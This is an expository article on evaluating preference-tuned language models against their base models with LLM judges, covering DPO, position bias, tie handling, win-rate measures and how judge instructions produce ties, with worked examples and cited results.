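# Measuring how far preference-tuned language models differ from their base models under LLM judges

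## Base models, preference tuning and LLM judges

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. The model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better. To find out what this stage changed, researchers often give the same prompts to the tuned model and the base model it started from, then ask a third language model, the LLM judge, which answer to each prompt is better. Each verdict is a win, a loss or a tie for the tuned model, and researchers use the shares of each to measure how much the tuning changed the model and whether it helped.

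The method is quick and cheap, but interpreting its results requires some knowledge of the training that preceded preference tuning, because "starting model" can mean quite different things.

### From pretraining to preference pairs

A pretrained model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. If a user types a question, the most likely continuation may be an answer, but it may also be another question or the rest of an imagined forum thread. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called this objective misaligned because predicting web pages is a different task from following a user's instructions.

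Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a base model's training on example answers, after which the model usually answers like an assistant. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to demonstrate the desired behaviour on about 13,000 prompts, then trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations.

Good demonstrations take a lot of work to write, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better, so preference tuning uses these comparisons. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of model outputs for 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which output the labellers would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to train the SFT model to produce outputs with a high predicted reward. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback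 (RLHF).

Preference labels no longer always come directly from people. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) built some of their preference pairs without new human labels. They sampled five answers per prompt from the model they were about to tune, scored them with a small ranking model, and kept the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. A model tuned on such pairs learns the ranking model's preferences, which may not match people's.

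### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the aim of RLHF, which is to make the expected reward high while paying a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. A number β sets the weight of the penalty, and KL divergence, a measure of distance between probability distributions, gives the size of the drift. The best possible model under this aim has a known form:

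$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal model scales the reference model's probability for each answer up or down according to the reward r. The term Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities and Z(x). Because Z(x) depends only on the prompt, it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt.

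The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other. Let h(y) stand for the log ratio of the probabilities that the model in training and the reference model give to an answer y:

$$h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Putting the pieces together gives the DPO loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

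$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\bigr)\bigr]$$

- x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. D is the set of preference pairs, and the symbol E takes the average over it.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer y; θ stands for its weights.
- π_ref is the reference model, normally a fixed copy of the SFT model from which training starts.
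- σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and maps zero to 0.5.
- β multiplies both log ratios.

Suppose, for example, that the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.01 and the rejected answer 0.08. (Real answers run to hundreds of tokens and have far smaller probabilities, but the loss depends only on ratios.) Training starts from an exact copy of the reference model, so both ratios equal 1, both logarithms equal 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. The loss starts at this value for every pair and every β, even when the reference model already gives the preferred answer the higher probability, so the model can lower it only by moving away from the reference.

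If training raises the probability of the preferred answer from 0.01 to 0.02 and cuts that of the rejected one from 0.08 to 0.04, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their natural logarithms differ by 1.386. Equivalently, the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one rise fourfold, from 1:8 to 1:2. How much this shift lowers the loss depends on β.

| β | Loss after the odds shift by a factor of 4 | Shift in the odds that would bring the loss to 0.223 |
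|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.626 | about 1,050,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.405 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.223 | 4 |

With β at 1, a modest shift in the model's odds removes most of the loss. With β at 0.1, the same shift hardly lowers the loss, and the model has to change its odds about a million-fold to get the same reduction. A smaller β therefore lets the tuned model move further from its reference, though the learning rate and the length of training also limit how far it gets. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment. Two teams that use the same preference data but different values of β will end up with different tuned models, so a tuned model's win rate over its base depends partly on β.

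The loss can fall while the rejected answer remains more likely than the preferred one. In the example, it is still twice as likely after the shift. The loss would be the same if the preferred answer had fallen to 0.005 and the rejected one to 0.01, because it depends only on the gap between the two log ratios. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training examples. A falling loss is thus weak evidence about what the model will write, so researchers have to compare the generated answers.

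### What counts as the base model

"Base model" commonly means a pretrained model that has had no instruction training, but it can also mean whatever model preference tuning started from. The second definition is the useful one for comparisons, as long as one also states how much training the starting model had already received.

The two meanings of "base model" are easily confused, as the case of OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B shows. *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences* (Bernardelle and Demartini, 2024), a study of how results change with the volume of preference data, calls it a base model. The developer's model card, *OpenHermes 2.5* (Teknium), describes it as a fine-tune of Mistral-7B-v0.1 on 1,000,000 entries, most of them generated by GPT-4, and lists Mistral-7B-v0.1 as the base. OpenHermes was therefore already a capable chat assistant, although the study refers to it as the model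 "without alignment".

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, made the opposite choice. They started from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with no instruction tuning, so that they could attribute later differences more directly to the preference method. However, a tuned model can beat such a base partly because it has learned to treat the prompt as a request. The training answers came from instruction-tuned models, so the tuned model could also learn an assistant's manner from the preference data. These effects account for much less of a win over OpenHermes, which already responded like an assistant before preference tuning.

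Preference-tuned models do not always beat their base models by a large margin. In Haldar and colleagues' experiments, win rates ranged from about 49% to 95%, depending on the model and the method. With a version of DPO for ranked lists, the tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama won 69% of comparisons with its base, while the tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama won slightly under half.

Human ratings of InstructGPT give a rough idea of how much win rates depend on the baseline. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to raw GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. InstructGPT was the same in both comparisons, so some of its lead over raw GPT-3 came from GPT-3 not identifying what kind of text the user wanted. InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons against a baseline with SFT but no preference tuning.

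In Meng and colleagues' experiments, the less-trained starting model did not always gain more from preference tuning. They ran DPO on two kinds of Mistral model. In the "Base" set-up, they gave the raw model SFT themselves before DPO. In the "Instruct" set-up, they started from the developer's released chat model, whose earlier training is not public; they say it is unclear whether it includes RLHF. On AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent, DPO raised the win rate from 6.2% to 12.5% in the Base set-up and from 14.7% to 24.9% in the Instruct set-up. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical queries and uses an older GPT-4 as the opponent, the Base set-up gained more, rising from 1.3% to 10.4%, while the Instruct set-up rose from 12.6% to 16.3%. The preference data also differed between the set-ups, so the starting model is not the only possible cause of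 these differences.

### Why a language model does the judging

Standard benchmarks mostly test short answers that a program can check, but preference tuning mostly changes longer, open-ended answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues observed in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) that users strongly prefer chat models to the base models they were tuned from, even though the two score almost the same on benchmarks such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge.

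"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" compares the raw LLaMA-13B with Vicuna-13B, a chat model the same researchers fine-tuned from it. In one example, after a multiple-choice question about the effect of central-bank bond purchases, the user asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA's list repeats the phrase about increasing the money supply three times, while Vicuna's covers interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, acting as judge, picked Vicuna and gave the repetition as a reason. A multiple-choice score would not have measured this difference between the follow-up answers.

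People can compare two models' answers, but Zheng and colleagues describe human evaluation as very slow and costly. In their pairwise format, an LLM judge receives a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. They report that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

Agreement at that level does not guarantee an accurate win rate. Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with people's on summaries of forum posts, pairing each method's summaries with those of the same RLHF-trained model. For the SFT model, GPT-4's verdict matched the human one in 79% of cases, but the model's win rate was 32% under GPT-4 and 43% under human judges. The win rate also depended on the prompt. DPO won 47% of comparisons when GPT-4 was asked only which summary was better, and 54% when it was also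 asked which was more concise, compared with 58% under human judges. The human samples were small, with 122 respondents for the SFT model and 272 for DPO, but the gaps are as large as many of the improvements reported in papers.

### Difference, preference and alignment

It is easy to confuse three questions about a judge's verdicts: how often the judge reports any difference between the models, which model it favours when it does, and whether the favoured model is better aligned.

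Suppose two tuned models are each compared with its own base on 100 prompts. Model A has 30 wins, 30 losses and 40 ties, and model B has 20 wins, 5 losses and 75 ties. The judge told A apart from its base on 60 prompts and B on only 25, but A's net win rate (wins minus losses) is zero and B's is 15 percentage points. By these verdicts, A changed more but improved less. Some set-ups make it impossible to recover how often the answers differed. Haldar and colleagues required their judge to rank the two answers every time, so even nearly identical answers produced a winner.

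Bernardelle and Demartini use the tie rate to judge both whether tuning changed a model and whether it improved it. They found that the tie rate tended to fall as they added preference data, and took this as a sign of "clearer differentiation and better alignment". Fewer ties do support the claim about differentiation, but ties would also fall if the tuned model had become reliably worse. The study's separate figures for wins minus losses are needed to show whether the model improved.

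Whether a preferred model is also better aligned depends first on whose preferences count. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fitted GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to human values in general. They also tested specific behaviours separately from the preference comparisons. On tasks where the answer should draw only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful language, but showed no significant improvement on two standard tests of social bias. These differences cannot be inferred from the 85% preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3.

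## How a tuned model and its base are compared

Comparing a tuned model with its base requires choosing the prompts, how to sample answers, what instructions to give the judge and how to process its verdicts. Each choice can change the result, so two teams can report quite different win rates for the same two models.

The common form of this procedure comes from MT-Bench, a set of questions and judging rules that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. They introduced it alongside Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *FairJudge* (2026), a paper about making LLM judges more consistent, credits both with establishing scalable evaluation by pairwise comparison.

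### Choosing prompts

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Every question has two turns. In one question, the model first writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it with every sentence starting with the letter A. With one verdict per turn, a full run gives 160 verdicts.

The second turn is harder to judge because each model continues from its own first answer. When Zheng and colleagues put the two turns into separate prompts, GPT-4 sometimes confused one model's earlier answer with the other's. The results improved when they showed the judge both full conversations and told it to focus on the second question.

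Other prompt sets, such as AlpacaEval, are larger but have only one turn. Some researchers hold back part of their own preference data for testing. Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) collected 10,000 coding instructions for *CodeUltraFeedback*, used 9,500 for DPO and kept 500 as a benchmark. A win on held-back prompts shows that the model learned something from the data that applies to similar requests. Haldar and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback prompts and tested on AlpacaEval, which is a better check of whether the change carries over to other requests.

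### Sampling answers

Language models turn next-token probabilities into an answer in two main ways. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. Random sampling draws tokens according to their probabilities, and a temperature setting controls how often unlikely tokens appear.

Haldar and colleagues limited each answer to 1,024 new tokens and used greedy decoding because it removes sampling variation, so any difference between the answers must come from training. But greedy answers can be a poor guide to the size of the change. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, and tuning raises the probability of the better one from 10% to 40%. Greedy decoding still produces the worse answer, so the judge receives identical answers from both models, although random sampling would produce the better answer four times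 as often as before. On another question, a shift from 49% to 51% would change the greedy answer.

Random sampling is closer to how people usually use chat models. But two samples from the same model also differ, so some wins and losses would appear even if tuning had no effect.

### Instructing the judge

Under the MT-Bench instructions, the judge must decide which assistant better follows the user's instructions and answers the question, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must not favour an answer for its position, its length or the assistant's name. The judge writes a short explanation before giving a verdict of A, B or a tie.

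LLM judges differ in what they write before choosing an answer. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of LLM judges, includes one that is prompted to give only its preferred answer, without explanation. Another, the Arena-Hard judge, writes its own answer to the question before it analyses the other two. Working out an answer first can greatly reduce a judge's errors when the question has a correct answer. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions with answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, each pair in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. The number fell to 6 when the researchers told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when they generated its solution separately and included it in the prompt as a reference.

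A judge can also score each answer separately, with the higher score counted as a win and equal scores as a tie. Weyssow and colleagues had their judge rate each answer from 1 to 10 against a reference answer. Separate scoring takes fewer judgments when there are many models to compare, but the results can conflict with the same judge's direct comparisons. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) used a five-point scale and found such conflicts in 28% of pairs with GPT-4o as judge and 23% with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. These included cases where the scores were equal but the judge preferred one answer in a direct comparison. Finer scales made conflicts less common.

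The choice of judge can matter even more than the format. In Weyssow and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised an SFT coding model's average score from 5.83 to 7.08 with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, but only from 5.84 to 5.85 with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and the same reference answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo had also produced the ratings used to build the preference data, so its scores measured how well the coding model had learned the preferences in those ratings.

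### Position bias and the order swap

LLM judges often favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure this position bias, Zheng and colleagues sampled two answers from GPT-3.5 to each of the 80 first-turn questions, then asked three judges to compare them in both orders. An unbiased judge would give the same verdict whichever answer came first.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
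|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The remaining cases were formatting errors. These judges date from 2023, and the test was hard because both answers came from the same model. When the answers came from different models, GPT-4 was consistent in 67.5% of cases for GPT-3.5 against Claude-v1 and 98.8% for GPT-3.5 against the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Position bias is therefore likely to be worst when tuning has made only a small difference.

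Consistency also depends on the type of prompt. Verdicts stayed the same after the swap for 86% of maths and coding questions, but for only 42% of writing questions and 36% of humanities questions. A prompt set with a lot of open-ended writing will therefore produce inconsistent verdicts more often than a set of coding problems, even with the same models and judge.

Telling the judge to ignore the order of the answers seems to do little. Removing both that instruction and the request for an explanation from the prompt lowered GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 62.5%, or two questions out of 80. Adding three examples of good judgments raised consistency to 77.5%, but GPT-4's agreement with people stayed about the same.

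The more reliable remedy is to swap the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues ran every comparison twice, once in each order, and counted a win only if the judge preferred the same answer both times. They counted inconsistent results as ties.

| Verdict with the tuned model's answer first | Verdict with it second | Combined verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Win | Win | Win |
| Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Tie | Tie | Tie |
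| Win | Loss | Tie |
| Loss | Win | Tie |
| Win or loss | Tie | Tie |
| Tie | Win or loss | Tie |

Under this rule, ties include pairs that the judge rated equal and pairs for which it preferred different responses in the two orders. A win in one order and a tie in the other also counts as a tie, though another team might reasonably count it as a win.

Zheng and colleagues mention judging each pair only once, with the answers' positions assigned at random, to reduce the number of judgments. Suppose a judge must always pick a winner, and on 30% of prompts it picks whichever answer comes first. On the other 70%, it picks the tuned model's answer 60% of the time.

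| Procedure | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned answer always first | 72% | 0% | 28% | +44 points |
| Tuned answer always second | 42% | 0% | 58% | −16 points |
| Random order, judged once | 57% | 0% | 43% | +14 points |
| Both orders, inconsistent verdicts become ties | 42% | 30% | 28% | +14 points |

If the judge always sees the two models' responses in the same order, the same tuned model can look far better or worse than its base, depending on which response comes first. Randomizing the order and judging every pair in both orders give the same difference between wins and losses on average, but only judging both orders shows that position decided 30% of the verdicts.

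### Agreement with people

To evaluate the judge's verdicts, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. They defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, such as GPT-4 and a participant, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. The agreement rate depends heavily on whether ties are counted.

| Comparison | Agreement with ties included | Agreement with ties excluded |
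|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people, MT-Bench first turn | 66% | 85% |
| People with one another, MT-Bench first turn | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and people, Chatbot Arena | 64% | 87% |
| Two judges answering at random | 33% | 50% |

The often-quoted figure of more than 80% agreement between LLM judges and humans covers only comparisons in which both picked a winner. On the first turn of MT-Bench, that is 859 of 1,343 comparisons, so the figure excludes more than a third of the data.

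The same numbers can be used to estimate roughly how often GPT-4 and people agree about ties. They gave the same verdict in about 886 of the 1,343 comparisons (66%), and in about 730 of the 859 where neither called a tie (85%). Both therefore called a tie in about 156 comparisons, only about a third of the 484 in which at least one did. One likely reason is that the human participants were asked to use the tie button sparingly, whereas GPT-4 was not, and its inconsistent verdicts also counted as ties.

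Agreement also depends on how different the two models are. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models had similar win rates, and nearly always when one was far better. Many preference-tuned models are only slightly better than their bases, so the 70% figure is probably more relevant to them.

### Forcing the judge to choose

Unlike MT-Bench, the evaluation by Haldar and colleagues compared each tuned model only with its own base, on the 805 AlpacaEval instructions, and did not let the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, declare a tie. They also do not describe swapping the order of the two responses, so it is unclear how much position bias affected the results.

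The f-RPO paper tests two versions of its method for training on ranked lists of answers. The versions differ in how they measure the distance between probability distributions. The paper compares them with PL-DPO, which extends DPO to ranked lists, and with Mallows-RCPO, which uses a different statistical model of rankings. The table gives the share of prompts on which the judge preferred each tuned model to its base.

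| Training method | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-RPO (total variation) | 81.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 55.3% |
| f-RPO (reverse KL) | 70.1% | 69.1% | 88.3% | 51.2% |
| Mallows-RCPO | 58.8% | 61.7% | 83.2% | 50.8% |
| PL-DPO | 56.5% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 48.6% |

Because there are no ties, 50% means the tuned model and its base did equally well. The best result for Llama 8B, 55.3%, is only slightly higher.

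Two quite different outcomes could produce that 55%. Tuning might have made Llama 8B's answers clearly better on 55% of prompts and clearly worse on 45%. Or it might have improved about 11% of the answers and left the other 89% equally good, with the judge effectively choosing at random on those. The model would have changed far more in the first case than in the second.

### From verdicts to rates

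Let W, T and L be the numbers of wins, ties and losses for the tuned model, and let N be their total. The three basic rates are:

$$w = \frac{W}{N}, \qquad t = \frac{T}{N}, \qquad l = \frac{L}{N}, \qquad w + t + l = 1$$

Here w is the win rate, t the tie rate and l the loss rate. Researchers also use three combined measures:

$$\text{net win rate} = w - l$$

$$\text{win rate with half-credit for ties} = w + \frac{t}{2}$$

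$$\text{win rate without ties} = \frac{w}{w + l}$$

Papers may use "win rate" for any of these except the net figure. Suppose a full MT-Bench run produces 62 wins, 66 ties and 32 losses.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 62 / 160 | 38.75% |
| Tie rate | 66 / 160 | 41.25% |
| Loss rate | 32 / 160 | 20% |
| Win rate with half-credit for ties | (62 + 33) / 160 | 59.4% |
| Win rate without ties | 62 / (62 + 32) | 66.0% |
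| Net win rate | (62 − 32) / 160 | 18.75 points |

The same verdicts thus give a "win rate" of 38.75%, 59.4% or 66.0%. The tuned model won almost twice as often as it lost, but a reader who sees only the first figure might think that it usually lost.

When ties count as half a win, a 50% win rate means that wins and losses are equal, however many ties there are. This win rate equals (1 + net win rate) / 2, so it carries the same information as the net win rate. In the example, (1 + 0.1875) / 2 gives 59.4%. It is also the best match for a forced-choice win rate, such as those in the f-RPO study, provided the judge splits its choices evenly on pairs it would otherwise call ties.

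The win rate without ties can be misleading when ties are common. A model with 2 wins, 1 loss and 157 ties has a win rate of 66.7% by this measure, slightly higher than in the example, although the judge preferred its answer to the base's in only 2 of 160 comparisons. Its net win rate is 0.6 points.

Some papers report only the tie rate and the net win rate, but this is enough to recover the other two, because:

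$$w + l = 1 - t, \qquad w - l = \text{net win rate}$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 2l on the left, so:

$$l = \frac{1 - t - \text{net win rate}}{2}$$

In the example, the loss rate is (1 − 0.4125 − 0.1875) / 2 = 0.20, or 32 losses. Adding the equations instead gives the win rate, (1 − t + net win rate) / 2. With both rates, a reader can check whether a falling tie rate came with more wins, more losses or both.

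### Choosing the opponent

Comparing a tuned model with its base is the most direct way to measure what tuning changed. Another way is to compare both with the same third model, usually a strong one, and see whether the tuned model does better. This is more useful for ranking many models at once, and Arena-Hard does it with GPT-4 as the fixed opponent. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) reports that Arena-Hard's developers found its results tracked human votes in Chatbot Arena better than other common automatic benchmarks did.

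However, a strong opponent can hide differences between weak models. One of Meng and colleagues' Mistral models won only 1.3% of its Arena-Hard comparisons before DPO, and a somewhat better or worse model would also have lost nearly all of them.

The choice of opponent also affects how to interpret a change in the tie rate. Weyssow and colleagues compared versions of CodeLlama-7B-Instruct with GPT-4-Turbo. Before tuning, the model won no more than 10.8% of comparisons. The changes after tuning were as follows, with the last two columns calculated from the first two:

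| Tuning | Win rate | Tie rate | Loss rate | Net win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +4.8 points | +15.4 points | −20.2 points | +25.0 points |
| SFT, then DPO | +6.2 points | +16.4 points | −22.6 points | +28.8 points |

About three-quarters of the reduction in losses came from extra ties, so the win rate alone understates the improvement. The higher tie rate was a sign of improvement here because the tuned model was catching up with a stronger opponent.

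Tuning should normally lower a model's tie rate against its base. Training starts from a copy of the base, so greedy decoding at first gives identical answers, which Zheng and colleagues found their judges always called a tie. The tie rate would therefore start at 100% and fall as tuning changed the answers enough for the judge to prefer one. With random sampling, it would start lower but should still tend to fall. A rising tie rate against the base would thus suggest that the two models' answers are becoming harder to tell apart, whereas against GPT-4-Turbo it can mean that the model is improving.

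Win rates against different bases are not comparable. In the f-RPO results, the best tuned Llama 3B won 94.8% of comparisons and the best tuned Llama 8B won 55.3%. The smaller model was not necessarily better, because each was compared with a different base and the 3B base may have been much easier to beat. Comparing training methods within one column of the table is fairer, since every tuned model in a column was compared with the same base.

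### Why indirect comparisons are unsafe

When a tuned model and its base have not been compared directly, their win rates against a third model can suggest which is better but give little indication of how often it would win. For example, if the base model wins 10% of comparisons with GPT-4 and the tuned version wins 20%, the tuned model would probably beat its base.

Suppose a judge ranks the answers to each of 100 prompts consistently and without ties, and the tuned model beats GPT-4 on 20 prompts while the base beats it on 10. If the tuned model beats GPT-4 on a prompt where the base loses to it, the tuned answer must be better than the base's. There are only 10 such prompts if the tuned model also won on all 10 prompts that the base won. On the other 90, both models beat GPT-4 or both lost to it, so either could have given the better answer. The tuned model's win rate against its base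 could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

Even the direction of a result may not carry over. Imagine three models and three prompts, with these rankings:

| Prompt | Best answer | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Model A beats B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two of the three, and C beats A on two of the three. The judge's verdicts are consistent on each prompt, but the overall win rates form a cycle.

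Real judges also give inconsistent verdicts on single prompts. Wang and colleagues looked for two kinds of non-transitive verdict. In the first, the judge prefers answer A to B and B to C, but does not prefer A to C. In the second, it rates A and B as tied and B and C as tied, but prefers one of A and C to the other. They took questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, had each pair of answers judged in both orders, and recorded a tie when the two verdicts disagreed. The table gives the share of answer sets with at least one violation.

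| Judge | Sets of four answers | Sets of five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.4% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 24.3% |

The rates are higher for sets of five partly because five answers contain ten groups of three, compared with four in a set of four. Still, GPT-4o produced at least one violation in almost a quarter of the sets of five.

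Wang and colleagues found that most violations involved ties. Such violations are not necessarily mistakes. If B is slightly better than A, and C slightly better than B, a judge might miss both small differences but notice the larger one between A and C. In an indirect comparison, two tuned models can therefore both tie with a third and still differ from each other.

Their proposed fix adds up the judge's probability for each outcome (win, tie or loss) across the two orders and picks the outcome with the highest total, so fewer pairs end as ties. This reduced violations in sets of five from 24.3% to 6.0% for GPT-4o and from 15.2% to 4.4% for Llama 3.1 70B. It does not prevent circular win rates across prompts, which can arise even with a perfectly consistent judge. To find out which of two tuned models a judge prefers, researchers need to compare their answers directly.

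## What a tie means

A high tie rate sometimes means that a tuned model and its base are hard to tell apart, but ties can have other causes. Both answers may succeed, or both may fail. The judge may also change its choice when the answers swap places, use scores that are too coarse, or have instructions that discourage it from choosing. Many of these ties reflect the judge or the questions more than the effect of tuning.

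### When a tie is the right verdict

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) built the benchmark TraceJudgeBench to test what ties mean. LLM judges often favour an answer that displays sources even when the sources add nothing. The usual remedy is to tell the judge to ignore citations and formatting, and Zhao and colleagues wanted to know whether this also makes the judge miss real differences.

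Most of their questions come from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one document. Each pair has a plain answer and one with citation-like features such as source titles. The pairs fall into groups according to how much the content differs:

- **Equivalent pairs** (200 from HotpotQA and 200 from FinQA, a set of financial questions) have the same content, so a tie is correct.
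- **Soft pairs** (100) have the same final answer and main evidence, but the plain answer explains its reasoning a little more specifically.
- **Moderate pairs** (100) have the same correct final answer, but the cited answer leaves out or weakens a necessary step in the evidence.

One moderate question asks where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers give Coahuila, Mexico, and include evidence about a group called the Mascogos, but only the plain answer includes the evidence that connects the Mascogos to the Black Seminoles.

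Two graduate students compared the soft and moderate pairs without knowing which answer was supposed to be better. Both preferred the plain answer in 91 of the 100 moderate pairs, but in only one of the 100 soft pairs. A tie is correct on equivalent pairs and reasonable on soft pairs, where people also find the difference too small to matter. On most moderate pairs it is a mistake, because the judge did not report a difference that both students saw. Zhao and colleagues call this last kind a "resolution-destroying" tie.

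### How instructions create ties

Zhao and colleagues gave the judges the same pairs under five prompts, each stricter than the last. The table shows how often each judge returned a tie on the moderate pairs.

| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: choose the better answer, or a tie if they are equally good | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
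| L1: do not prefer an answer just because it looks cited | 0% | 2.5% | 3% | 2% | 0.5% |
| L2: ignore citations, length and polish unless they affect correctness or add necessary information | 1% | 9% | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| L3: judge correctness first, then use support and reasoning to break ties | 1% | 28.5% | 21% | 8% | 57% |
| L4: choose a tie if both final answers are correct, even if one has better support | 98% | 89% | 85% | 74.5% | 48% |

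The L4 results are unsurprising because the prompt instructs the judge to ignore the difference between the answers. L2 and L3 are more informative because they resemble instructions that researchers commonly use. L3 instructs the judge to break ties by how complete the support is, which is where the moderate pairs differ. Gemma still returned a tie 57% of the time, although it never did so on the same answers with the L0 prompt.

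These extra ties fell mainly on pairs where people had a preference. With L3, Claude tied on 42% of the moderate pairs and DeepSeek on 33%, but people had also tied on only about 12% of Claude's ties and 15% of DeepSeek's. People had tied on 9% of all the moderate pairs, so choosing pairs at random would have matched the human ties almost as well.

A judge can have a low tie rate because it reacts strongly to something irrelevant, so a judge that rarely ties is not necessarily better. With the L0 prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer in 86% of comparisons on the equivalent HotpotQA pairs, where it should have called a tie. On the soft pairs, it chose the less specific answer about half the time because that answer had citations. The L1 warning reduced that rate to zero.

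The effect of a prompt also depends on the material. Zhao and colleagues made another 50 moderate pairs from FinQA, in which the weaker answer skips a step in the arithmetic. With L3, DeepSeek chose the better answer in only 46% of comparisons, but Claude chose it in 94%, far more often than Claude did on HotpotQA. Rewording L2 and L3 without changing their meaning made little difference to Claude's verdicts. But when a reworded prompt required a tie whenever the final answers matched, Claude declared a tie every time.

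Judges can ignore citations and still compare the rest of the answers. In a two-step procedure called TRACE, the judge first converts both answers into records that list their supporting facts, reasoning and missing support, but no citations. It then compares the records. With TRACE, all five judges chose the better answer in at least 96.5% of comparisons on the moderate HotpotQA pairs. TRACE costs more than five times as much as a single judgment, and the first step may already do some of the judging by listing what is missing. Still, the judges could detect differences in pairs they had called ties under L3.

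Instructions also affect when people call a tie. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had two experts compare pairs of web pages that different models had built for the same request. Without detailed criteria, the experts agreed on 65% of pairs with ties included and 91% with ties excluded, so a large part of their disagreement was about when to call a tie. In a test with a checklist written for each request, agreement rose to 92% with ties included and 95.5% with ties excluded.

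### Ties from coarse scores

When a judge scores each answer separately, two answers tie if they get the same score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied how such ties affect best-of-N selection, where a model generates several answers to a prompt and the one with the highest score is kept. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100.

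GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of pairs tied, compared with 16.1% under the reference scores that came with the data. Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly, again allowing ties, to find out whether it could detect differences that were missing from its scores.

| Method, on the same 7,000 pairs | Tie rate | Agreement with the reference when neither tied |
|---|---|---|
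| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% |

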